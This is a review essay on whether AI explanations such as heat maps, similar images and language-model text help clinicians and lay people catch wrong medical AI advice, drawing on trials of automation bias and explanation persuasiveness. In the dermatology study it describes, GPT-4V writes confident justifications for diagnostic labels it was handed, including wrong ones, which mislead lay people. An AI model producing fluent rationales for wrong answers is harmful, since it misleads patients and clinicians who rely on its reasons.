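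Many of the Michigan participants may not have known to look for signs of bias in the heat maps. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6% had used software that supports clinical decisions. A clinician who doesn't know that a model can use age as a shortcut has little reason to read colour on the bones as a sign of it.

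### What a heat map leaves out

Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, give several reasons to doubt heat maps, including that they mark a place without showing what the model detected there. The pneumonia model's fault lay entirely in what it detected, which the heat maps did not show.

A doctor can even mistake colour on the bones for a finding in the lung, because a chest X-ray is flat. The ribs lie in front of and behind the lungs, so colour on a rib is usually also on lung tissue. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia can look under the colour, find a faint haze and take it as the reason for the rating. Similarly, colour on the soft tissue of an obese patient's chest might suggest swelling from fluid, which would fit heart failure.

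*Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) describes an earlier model for the same three diseases that gave weight to pacemakers when predicting heart failure. People with heart failure often have pacemakers, so a heat map that highlighted the device would look sensible. But the researchers warned that the model might do badly on heart failure patients without a pacemaker, or overestimate the risk of heart failure when other evidence pointed to another disease. The heat map would look just as sensible for a patient whose pacemaker was unrelated to their current illness.

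The same paper says one possible benefit of models is that they may pick up features clinicians do not usually consider. This gives doctors a reasonable argument for accepting a heat map that highlights an unexpected area, since the model may have found a sign of disease that people miss. A single image can't show whether the model has done so or made a mistake.

Doctors can recognise a poor heat map when asked to judge it. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed maps from a model for a muscle disease. They complained of "very broad and generic" colouring, colour in the wrong places and areas left out. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. The Michigan clinicians were instead diagnosing a patient, and the map was one item among many. Eye-tracking experiments have studied whether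 doctors in that position look at explanations at all.

### Tests on models with known shortcuts

Studying a heat map carefully only helps if the map reveals the model's shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps do so for image models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or recognised dog breeds. They added an irrelevant signal (a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, they pasted the tag onto the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

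They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut. They took untagged images that the model had put in other classes, added the tag, and counted how many moved into the "before puberty" class. A model counted as reliant on the signal if more than 85% moved, and as normal if no signal moved 10% or more. This gave them pairs of models whose faults they knew.

The four heat map methods coloured the tag on tagged hand X-rays when the model relied on it. Their maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map with colour on the tag alone, where anything above 0.75 is high. But a normal model's maps of the same images also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so colour on the tag was weak evidence that a model relied on it. On images without a tag, the maps could not show this reliance, and a person who did not already suspect the tag would have had no clue. The methods worked poorly for the blur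 even when the researchers knew it was there. A filter applied to a whole X-ray, as in the Michigan trial's COPD model, is similarly hard to show on a heat map because it is not in any one place.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a model that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds, so explanations made people hesitate but not reject the model. Among participants whom the researchers had warned about possible shortcuts, the median was still 3 with heat maps. It fell to 2 only with a method called TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. With TCAV, the warning also lowered the median rating of normal models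 from 4 to 3, so it may have worked partly by making people more suspicious of models in general. Knowing that AI can be biased would probably not have been enough for the Michigan clinicians to use their heat maps well, although rating a dog-breed model is very different from practicing hospital medicine.

A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), disputed how Adebayo and colleagues had scored the explanations. It found that explanations often contain information about a model's reliance on a hidden shortcut, but in forms that people often cannot perceive. If so, a program that compares thousands of maps might detect a fault that a doctor would miss when looking at a single map.

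Heat maps have helped researchers find real shortcuts in models. According to Abgrall and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues examined models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using heat maps and a second method that altered images to bring out the features that separated the classes. They found that some of the models relied on the patient's position, or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray. These researchers were looking for such faults and could test a suspicion by changing the image, whereas a doctor on a ward has only one patient's heat map and no altered images to compare.

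Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, accept that explanations help with debugging but say the field should stop offering them as grounds for users' trust. They argue that an after-the-fact explanation is a second, simpler model. If it matched the first model completely, the first would not be a black box, so the explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts test the outputs against established knowledge and real results. They show why no after-the-fact explanation can be complete, but an incomplete one can still reveal the fault that matters. The heat map that highlighted the bones did show what the pneumonia model was using. It failed at the next step, when a clinician had to work out what the highlighting meant and act on it.

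### False reasons for insulin doses

The Michigan trial paired bad advice with explanations that exposed it. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried nearly the reverse in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, attaching deliberately false explanations to an AI system's ordinary advice. The system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its own explanations are feature weights, calculated with a method related to SHAP that also weights pairs of features. The developers had adjusted this method until a panel of specialists agreed that the results made medical sense.

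Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with both the dose and a genuine explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Their average distance from a specialist panel's recommended dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The second drop, which measures the explanation's effect, was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

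For ten cases, the researchers replaced the genuine explanation with a faulty one without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the weights among the features, so that a high blood sugar reading might appear as a reason to give less insulin, and had experts remove any combination that could be right in a rare patient. The explanations became less helpful and in some cases harmful. The four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience, were particularly susceptible.

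This suggests that wrong reasons can spoil otherwise helpful advice, but the evidence is weak. He and colleagues measured "benefit" with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a doctor who sensibly became less confident after noticing that the reasons were nonsense would have lowered the score. The paper's text gives no separate accuracy figure for the faulty explanations. The study had eight clinicians and ten cases, and the conditions always came in the same order, so one or two people could also have produced much of the pattern.

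### Was the Michigan trial a fair test?

People who favour explanations can argue that the trial tested a crude kind of explanation on people who had no training in it. A sentence such as "pneumonia rated likely because the patient is over 80" would have stated the fault outright, and the trial cannot show that such a sentence would have failed. Jabbour concluded that clinicians need better explanation tools. Experiments on skin images have compared heat maps with other kinds of explanation.

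The study was a favourable test of heat maps, though, because the biased models followed their rules without exception and the colour lay wholly on irrelevant areas. A real model is more likely to combine a shortcut with genuine signs of disease, and its map would then colour the lung as well as the bones. If clinicians did not use the obvious maps, there is little reason to expect ambiguous ones to help them more.

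The best evidence for the defenders comes from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), which showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students, with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation or with both. Three radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was. Explanations helped when good ones accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice. In those cases, text and heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over advice alone, and by 4.5 over heat maps alone. When good explanations accompanied wrong advice, or poor ones accompanied right advice, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

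These results roughly fit the Michigan trial. The two gains imply that well-matched heat maps alone added about 2 points (6.3 − 4.5), close to the 2.3 that the Michigan team found but could not distinguish from zero. A map that looks wrong when the advice is wrong may well help doctors a little, but far too little to make up for an 11-point loss.

Kayser and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with only a written explanation than with only a heat map. If the text was relatively correct medically, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had no explanation. Yet they ranked the written explanations highest and the heat maps lowest, and thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same model gave all the advice. An explanation can expose a fault only if it looks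 bad when the model is bad, so a developer who improved explanations until doctors liked them, or until they read like good radiology, could make wrong advice harder to reject.

The complaint about brief online vignettes is harder to settle, because conditions on a real ward could either weaken or strengthen the effect of a biased model. Clinicians there can examine the patient again or call a colleague, and they are responsible for the result. Someone who used the biased pneumonia model for months might notice that it flagged every old patient, whereas participants saw only three biased cases. On the other hand, Khera and colleagues, in an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, expect the usual time pressure to make automation bias worse. The participants were also young, with a median age of 34, and were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better. But clinicians like these participants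 decide on treatment for such patients, so the explanations would have to protect them from the model's bias.

### Hiding wrong ratings

The Michigan team next tried withholding wrong advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians similar cases of respiratory failure, with ratings from a model that made errors without a planted bias. For diseases the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its ratings. So the harm in the first trial can also occur when no bias has been planted.

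For about half of the clinicians, the researchers replaced each wrong rating with a message that the model "defers to you". They used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which ratings to hide, which no hospital could do, and also hid a few correct ratings so that the filter would be imperfect. Hiding the ratings restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message left more diseases untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing rating as a sign that the disease was unlikely, even though each had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, leaving a disease untreated may do more harm than treating one the patient does not have.

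## How doctors read explanations: eye tracking and thinking aloud

In the Michigan trial, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, but the clinicians' final answers could not show why. They may never have looked at the maps, or they may have studied them and seen nothing wrong. Other researchers have observed how doctors use explanations by tracking their eyes, timing their decisions or asking them to think aloud.

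### A simulated intensive-care ward

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors in a room with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a large screen for the AI. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. A researcher playing the nurse asked how much fluid to give over the next hour and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the doctors could keep or change their first answer.

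The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they gave far too much or too little of a drug. Each came with four explanations at once:

- A sentence on how much better the AI rated its doses than the alternatives.
- The predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death.
- The five features of the case that contributed most to the recommendation.
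- The three training examples that had influenced it most.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part, including the half who had no usable gaze data. The doctors said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. For about half of the other 17%, they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have caught the error, leaving 8% that nobody would have questioned. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

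Doctors may not have needed explanations to catch these errors. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and doctors could compare them with the dose they had just chosen themselves. They would probably have missed less obvious errors more often. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations helped.

Doctors could also reject a recommendation and still move their dose towards it. Festor and colleagues measured how far doctors moved from their first dose towards the AI's, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse also tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. This persuaded two junior doctors to allow a dose they had stopped.

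### Where the doctors looked

The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one place. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of this difference to the recommendation itself. Doctors fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

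The researchers conclude that explanations did not clearly protect doctors from bad advice. But attention to the explanations rose 25%, from 75 to 94, and attention to the whole screen rose 37%. With only 19 doctors, six of whom had five or more years of intensive-care experience, the study could easily have missed a real increase in attention to the explanations.

The explanations also gave doctors little reason to keep looking. For any one patient, they were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could not reveal what was wrong with an unsafe dose. Varying them would have required a larger experiment. The experiment tested whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, but not whether an explanation that exposed the error would have kept them looking.

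Doctors also didn't look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see no sign that the doctors were trying to work out why the advice was unsafe. But the doctors had just examined the patient and may have remembered enough to reject an extreme dose without checking again.

Gaze is an imperfect measure of what a doctor gets from an explanation. Doctors looked at the training examples the most for their size but rated them the least useful, at 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. The examples contained a lot of text, so doctors may have looked at them for longer because they took longer to read. The number of fixations did not correlate with the usefulness rating for any of the four explanations, so neither measure could replace the other.

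Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which AI advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor. The participants may have assumed that advice with an explanation was sound. Eye tracking cannot detect this reasoning, but people may reveal it when they think aloud.

### Thinking aloud about ear infections

Rosenbacke (2024), in *Heuristics and Errors in XAI-Augmented Clinical Decision-Making*, analysed what 11 Swedish doctors said as they predicted which of ten young children would have repeated ear infections. They could use seven risk factors, such as earlier infections, breastfeeding and family history. Each doctor judged every child three times, for a total of 330 decisions: alone, with the AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the average weight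 the model gave to each risk factor.

The doctors were told that the AI had passed validation and met national guidelines, but it was right about only six of the ten children. Predicting repeated infections for every child would have been correct for seven. The table shows the doctors' accuracy, from Rosenbacke's thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025).

| | Alone | With the AI's prediction | With prediction and explanation |
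|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (six children) | 53% | 67% | 79% |
| AI wrong (four children) | 45% | 32% | 25% |
| All ten children | 50% | 53% | 57% |

The thesis lists every answer, so readers can calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). In 31 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. Doctors switched to the right answer in 9 of these after seeing the prediction and in 18 by the end, so the explanation raised RAIR from 29% to 58%. In 20 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 14 of these after seeing the prediction but only 10 by the end, so RSR fell from 70% to 50%.

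The explanation seems to have made the AI more persuasive without helping doctors tell good advice from bad. But it always came last, so some doctors might have changed their minds on a third look anyway. The chart also described the model in general, so it could not show why a prediction was wrong for a particular child.

### False confirmation

False confirmation occurs when a doctor and an AI make the same error and their agreement stops the doctor from looking further. One child in the study had had one ear infection, was neither breastfed nor vaccinated, and had six siblings and a parent who smoked. Nine of the 11 doctors wrongly predicted repeated infections, and so did the AI. None of the nine changed their answer after seeing the prediction or the explanation.

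In 24 cases, the doctor and the AI made the same error from the start. Doctors corrected none of these errors after seeing the prediction and only one after seeing the explanation. "I don't change where I'm already correct," one doctor said, but that doctor had learned only that the AI agreed. On a ward, a doctor with this attitude might not order another test or ask a colleague. RAIR and RSR exclude shared errors, so the problem would not show up in either measure.

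The AI did not cause these errors, because the doctors had made them before seeing its predictions. The doctors might also have repeated their answers without the AI's confirmation, since people who learn nothing new usually have no reason to change their minds. No group judged the children three times without AI to test this. The doctors had no further tests to order, so the study could not show whether they would stop investigating. The evidence that agreement reassured them comes from what they said.

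It was also reasonable for doctors to keep an answer when the AI agreed with it. Doctors and the AI initially agreed in 59 cases and were right in 35 of them (59%), so changing every confirmed answer would have done more harm than good. But doctors were wrong to treat agreement as proof, because it was no more reliable than the AI's prediction alone, which was right 60% of the time.

The one doctor who corrected an error shared with the AI did so by applying the chart's weights independently of the AI's prediction. The same doctor also used the chart to overturn a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. Rosenbacke found a similar trade-off when reanalysing Chanda and colleagues' experiment on diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer. When clinicians had little trust in the AI's explained advice, they changed 50% of the errors they shared with it, compared with 2.3% when they had a lot of trust.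 But when trust was low, they also abandoned 40.5% of the correct answers they shared with it. Low-trust cases were harder, and clinicians may have reported low trust because they had already decided that the AI was wrong.

A study of eleven doctors can show that some doctors take agreement as proof, but not how common this is. The number of shared errors also depended on the study's design, since the AI was wrong about four of the ten children and doctors working alone did no better than chance. Nagendran and colleagues warn that thinking aloud can change how people approach a task, and a doctor's stated reason for a decision may not be the real one.

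### Faster agreement and slower disagreement

If agreement reassures people, they should decide faster when the AI agrees with them. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) timed 23 health professionals as they decided whether to admit ten fictional patients with cancer and COVID-19 to hospital. A tool called CORONET gave a severity score and a recommendation. For the last five patients, it also showed how the score compared with earlier patients' scores and which features had raised or lowered it.

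| Median time per patient | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Decision went against the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

With explanations, people took more than twice as long to disagree with the tool as to agree with it. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations reassured those who already agreed, which would be confirmation bias, and made the others reflect for longer. The evidence for longer reflection is uncertain, because the rise in time taken to disagree, from 61 to 84 seconds, was not statistically significant. Practice could explain the faster agreement, since the cases with explanations came last, but it would not explain slower disagreement. The extra time may also have caused disagreement, because someone who studies a case for longer is more likely to find a reason to overrule the tool.

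CORONET wrongly recommended discharging two patients who needed admission because of their recent chemotherapy, since it was designed to assess only the severity of COVID-19. Of the 23 professionals, 15 followed the wrong recommendation when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. The explanation may not be the reason for this difference, because each condition had only one such patient, and the problem may have been easier to spot in the patient shown with an explanation. The explanation listed features that the model used, so it could not alert professionals to a danger that the model didn't account for.

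### The mere exposure effect

Rosenbacke uses "mere exposure effect" to mean that people trust a prediction more simply because it comes with an explanation. In psychology, the term usually refers to people's growing preference for things they have encountered before. Doctors showed the effect Rosenbacke describes mostly when they were unsure of their own diagnosis.

Rosenbacke gives an example of doctors giving up a correct answer after seeing AI advice. The case was a breastfed child with one earlier ear infection and a family history of them. Five doctors correctly predicted that the child would not have repeated infections, but the AI predicted the opposite. Two doctors changed their answer when they saw the AI's prediction, and two more did so when they saw the chart, which left one with the correct answer. A doctor who switched after seeing the prediction said, "I changed my mind for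 those I was not sure."

Only the two doctors who switched after seeing the chart could have been responding to the explanation, and its content may have persuaded them. The chart gave family history a large weight, and this child had one. Separating the effect of an explanation's presence from that of its content requires a comparison with an empty explanation. Rosenbacke cites such an experiment by Eiband and colleagues, in which placebo explanations produced about as much trust as genuine ones. It is therefore plausible that an explanation's presence alone increases trust, but the ear infection study did not isolate that effect.

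Other cases suggest that doctors did pay attention to the content. In one case, the AI correctly predicted repeated infections for a child with no family history, and nine doctors disagreed. The chart changed only one doctor's mind. Another used the chart's weights to reject the correct advice, objecting that it was strange to predict infections in a child without a family history.

Doctors' comments about explanations were again a poor guide to their behaviour. One called explanations "a must" but changed four answers after seeing only the prediction and none after seeing the chart. Another, who said explanations improved trust, never changed an answer.

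### Explanations as causal stories

One doctor accepted a correct prediction after noticing the weight for daycare on the chart. The doctor recalled a daughter whose ear infections had returned "as soon as she went back to daycare". But the risk factor on the chart was siblings in daycare, and the patient had no siblings in daycare. The doctor had taken a number about the model as a sign of what causes ear infections, and that cause did not fit the patient.

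*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) argues that explanations based on features invite this mistake. For example, an explanation might list being over 56 as a reason a model rated someone as likely to stay unemployed. This means only that the person's age raised the model's output, but a reader can easily take it to mean that being over 56 keeps people out of work. Readers also have their own beliefs about causes, which usually involve a few prominent factors. When the explanation names the same factors, it seems to confirm those beliefs, and the reader becomes more confident in the assessment.

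Wan and colleagues tested this at six job centres in a European country, where counsellors rated each newly unemployed person's risk of being out of work for a year or more. All the counsellors saw an algorithm's rating, and those at three of the centres also saw the six features that had contributed most to it. The researchers inferred from the final ratings which features the counsellors considered important. They then compared cases in which at least four of these features were among the algorithm's top six with cases in which none were.

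The difference in confidence between these two kinds of case was 0.28 points larger on a five-point scale at the centres with explanations than at those without. This fits the theory, but the effect was small, and it shrank to 0.03 points when the comparison cases included those with one or two matching features. The researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres, so differences between the six centres could account for some of the result. They also inferred the counsellors' beliefs from ratings the counsellors gave after seeing the algorithm's ratings, which may have influenced their own.

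If the effect is real, explanations could introduce bias even when a model's predictions are fair. Wan and colleagues imagine two job candidates with equally good predicted performance. One candidate's explanation cites a PhD and the other's cites a certificate from Coursera, an online course provider. A manager who values PhDs feels more confident about the first candidate and hires that person. The experiment did not test this last step, because it measured the counsellors' confidence, not the quality of their decisions.

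## Skin diagnosis with four kinds of explanation

An explanation that tells a story about causes may persuade people more than one they have to interpret themselves, such as a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with doctors and people with no medical training, giving them the same advice about photographs of skin but with different explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department at Columbia University.

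### Eight versions of the advice

In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They first read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours and a large diameter. The photographs were split equally between melanomas and moles, and between patients with light and dark skin. The AI was right about ten of the 12.

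In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up on its own), Lyme disease, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer of immune cells that appears in the skin). The physicians had no list of likely answers, so guessing would rarely have worked. The AI's accuracy averaged about 79%.

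The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of advice:

- The AI's prediction and its confidence, with no further explanation.
- The prediction with a heat map.
- The prediction with three similar images from the training data.
- The prediction with a few lines of text from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can take images as input.

They also randomised the order. Some participants answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again. Others saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. With four kinds of advice and two orders, there were eight conditions.

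Two of the explanations could hardly have exposed an error by the AI. The similar images all had the diagnosis the AI had predicted, so they could not show lookalike cases with other diagnoses. GPT-4V wrote the other explanation, but a separate image model had made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V that model's label, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis in short bullet points. Lim and colleagues would call GPT-4V's text a justification rather than an explanation.

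### Lay people with right and wrong advice

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with AI. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for those who answered alone first.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
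| With language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Text explanations were best overall only because the AI was right on ten of every 12 images. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, text explanations would do more harm than good when the AI was right less than 61% of the time. The threshold for a prediction with no explanation is 63%. The thresholds are close because text explanations increased the gains and losses by similar proportions.

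Some of these differences could be due to chance. Text widened the gap between people's accuracy with right and wrong advice by 11.3 points compared with the bare prediction, a statistically significant effect (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). But the extra gain of about 5 points when the AI was right and the extra loss of about 6 when it was wrong were not significant separately. Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly between the four kinds of advice. So the evidence that text made people depend more on the AI is moderately good, but the sizes of the effects in the table are uncertain.

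Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior member of the team, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong model hurts people's performance more than a right one helps it. This is true per image, partly because people who are right 70% of the time can lose up to 70 percentage points when the AI is wrong but gain at most 30 when it is right.

Dividing the changes by these limits gives a rough estimate of relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). With the bare prediction, people corrected about 28% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, and kept about 79% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. With text, RAIR rose to about 44% and RSR fell to about 70%. These estimates assume that the images the AI got wrong were as hard for people as the others, and that nobody changed an answer the AI agreed with. They suggest that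 lay people were somewhat more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice, and that text made them accept more of both.

The AI also improved accuracy mainly on moles, by 11.1 points, compared with an insignificant 0.5 points on melanomas. It therefore mostly stopped people from mistaking moles for cancer, which could spare them worry and unnecessary appointments. But it did little to stop them from missing melanomas, which is far more dangerous. Melanomas also made up half of the photographs, a much higher share than among the moles people worry about at home.

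AI can still help lay people with a harder task. Lutton (2026) reports a randomised trial, published in *JAMA Dermatology*, in which participants tried to name skin conditions from photographs. Those with an AI tool were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those using standard methods such as a web search. The AI group was also more confident, but no better at understanding what care to seek next.

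### Why text might persuade

Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades lay people because it is easy to follow. People have to work out what a heat map means and compare similar images in detail, whereas text connects features of the image to a conclusion in confident, readable language. This can give people the feeling that they understand the diagnosis.

They also suggest that text changes how people see the image. A mole's edge may be slightly uneven, so that it could count as normal or irregular. Someone who has read "irregular border" looks for irregularity and finds it, and the image then seems to confirm the text that shaped what they saw. This would be a form of anchoring, with a description as the anchor instead of a number.

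One example in the paper is a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole with an unusual appearance. The AI wrongly predicted melanoma, and GPT-4V matched the mole's features to the melanoma criteria for symmetry, colour and border. One line read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A lay person could check this against the photograph and find it more or less true. The mistake was treating the asymmetry as a sign of cancer, and to notice it the person would need to know that benign moles can be asymmetrical too.

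According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented features. More often, it cited criteria that were only partly met or hard to judge from the photograph. So checking the text against the image would not reliably reveal an error. The AI also tended to fail on images with atypical or unexpected features, where a vague criterion is easiest to stretch.

People seemed to give little weight to the quality of the text. Three dermatologists had rated how correct and informative each explanation was, and agreed with each other only moderately. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained about 12 points more with text than with heat maps and 9 more than with similar images. When the AI was wrong but the explanation was rated good, they did about 12 points worse with text than with heat maps. Kayser and colleagues found a similar danger in medically sound text that accompanied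 wrong advice about chest X-rays.

When the AI was wrong, text explanations also made people's confidence correspond less closely to their accuracy than the other kinds of advice did. Columbia DBMI emphasises that a patient who arrives at a clinic sure of a wrong diagnosis may be harder to help than one who is unsure.

The experiment did not test fluency directly, because no group received the same reasons in awkward language. The text was also less like a story than the proposed mechanism implies, since the researchers asked for bullet points that were "as concise and short as possible". Its content may have mattered more than its style. The lay people had just learned the ABCDE rule, and the researchers told GPT-4V to follow the same rule, so participants already had reason to trust the criteria in the text, which the heat maps did not include.

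The instructions may also have made the text more persuasive. They told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the tone more confident. Text that listed evidence both for and against the diagnosis might have had a different effect.

GPT-4V is also much older than the models people use now. The researchers collected their data between March and September 2024. A newer model might detect that a label doesn't fit the image and decline to justify it, or it might justify a wrong label more skilfully. Newer systems still make mistakes that someone has to catch. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade publication, reports that AI models matched mid-career dermatologists but did worse than the most experienced ones in a test on a realistic mix of skin lesions.

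### Physicians with little to lose

The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it, a rise of 21.5 points. When all three of their diagnoses are counted, accuracy rose from 16.1% to about 60%. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by at most 2.1 points, and the change was not significant for any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them.

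Xu told Zewe that the contrast arises because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasons against their training, while a lay person uses those reasons to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy is weak evidence for it. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall by more than 11.5 points. If wrong advice with text had led them to change 30% of their right answers to wrong ones, roughly the share among lay people, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points (0.3 × 11.5). The experiment was far too small to detect that. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, so those who answered alone first probably gave only 20 or 30 right answers in total that wrong advice could have changed.

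Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with another. Someone who first thinks a rash is psoriasis and then accepts the AI's wrong suggestion of Lyme disease scores zero both times. Almost nine in ten of the physicians' first answers were wrong, so they could have followed a lot of wrong advice without their score changing.

Groh, Badri and colleagues measured such exchanges in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024). They asked dermatologists and primary care physicians from 39 countries to diagnose images of skin disease, again by typing up to three diagnoses. The physicians then saw an AI's suggestion without an explanation, and could ignore it, add it to their list or put it first. After each image, they learned the right answer.

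Physicians sometimes adopted the AI's errors, mostly when their own diagnoses were already wrong. When the AI was wrong, they replaced a correct first choice with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But when all three of their own diagnoses were also wrong, primary care physicians put the AI's wrong suggestion first in 14% of cases, and dermatologists did so in 10%. Exchanging one wrong diagnosis for another can still matter, because the two may lead to different treatments.

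Physicians' choices also depended on the layout of the screen. Groh and colleagues randomly reversed the order of the three buttons. When the button that ranked the suggestion first was at the bottom, physicians pressed it 9 percentage points less often. This lowered the accuracy of their first choice by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 among primary care physicians. Button position should not affect a physician who is resisting advice on medical grounds.

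The physicians in the experiment by Xu and colleagues also rejected a lot of correct advice. If they had copied the AI every time, their first choice would have been right about 80% of the time instead of 33%. When their first choice was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it only about 30% of the time, similar to the estimate for lay people with a bare prediction. Some physicians accepted the AI's answer as a second or third possibility, which is reasonable when the only evidence is one photograph. But their apparent skill at spotting errors may partly have been a general reluctance to change their first choice.

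Two comparisons support the idea that expertise itself makes people rely less on the AI. The lay people and physicians had done different tasks, but Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Among students and physicians together, those who knew more about skin disease were also less likely to defer to the AI. Still, physicians in other fields have followed wrong advice even when they would more often have been right on their own, as the radiologists did in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

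### Text and physicians' confidence

The explanations ranked differently for physicians. The bare prediction raised the accuracy of their first choice by 25.8 points, heat maps by 21.6, similar images by 21.0 and text by 17.7. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, but Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference between text and the bare prediction was not significant (−8.1 points, interval −20.7 to 4.4). There is no sign that text made physicians more accurate than the bare prediction did, but the interval is too wide to conclude that it made them less accurate.

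Text did seem to improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). When the AI was wrong, the match was also better with text than with the other kinds of advice. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about their answers.

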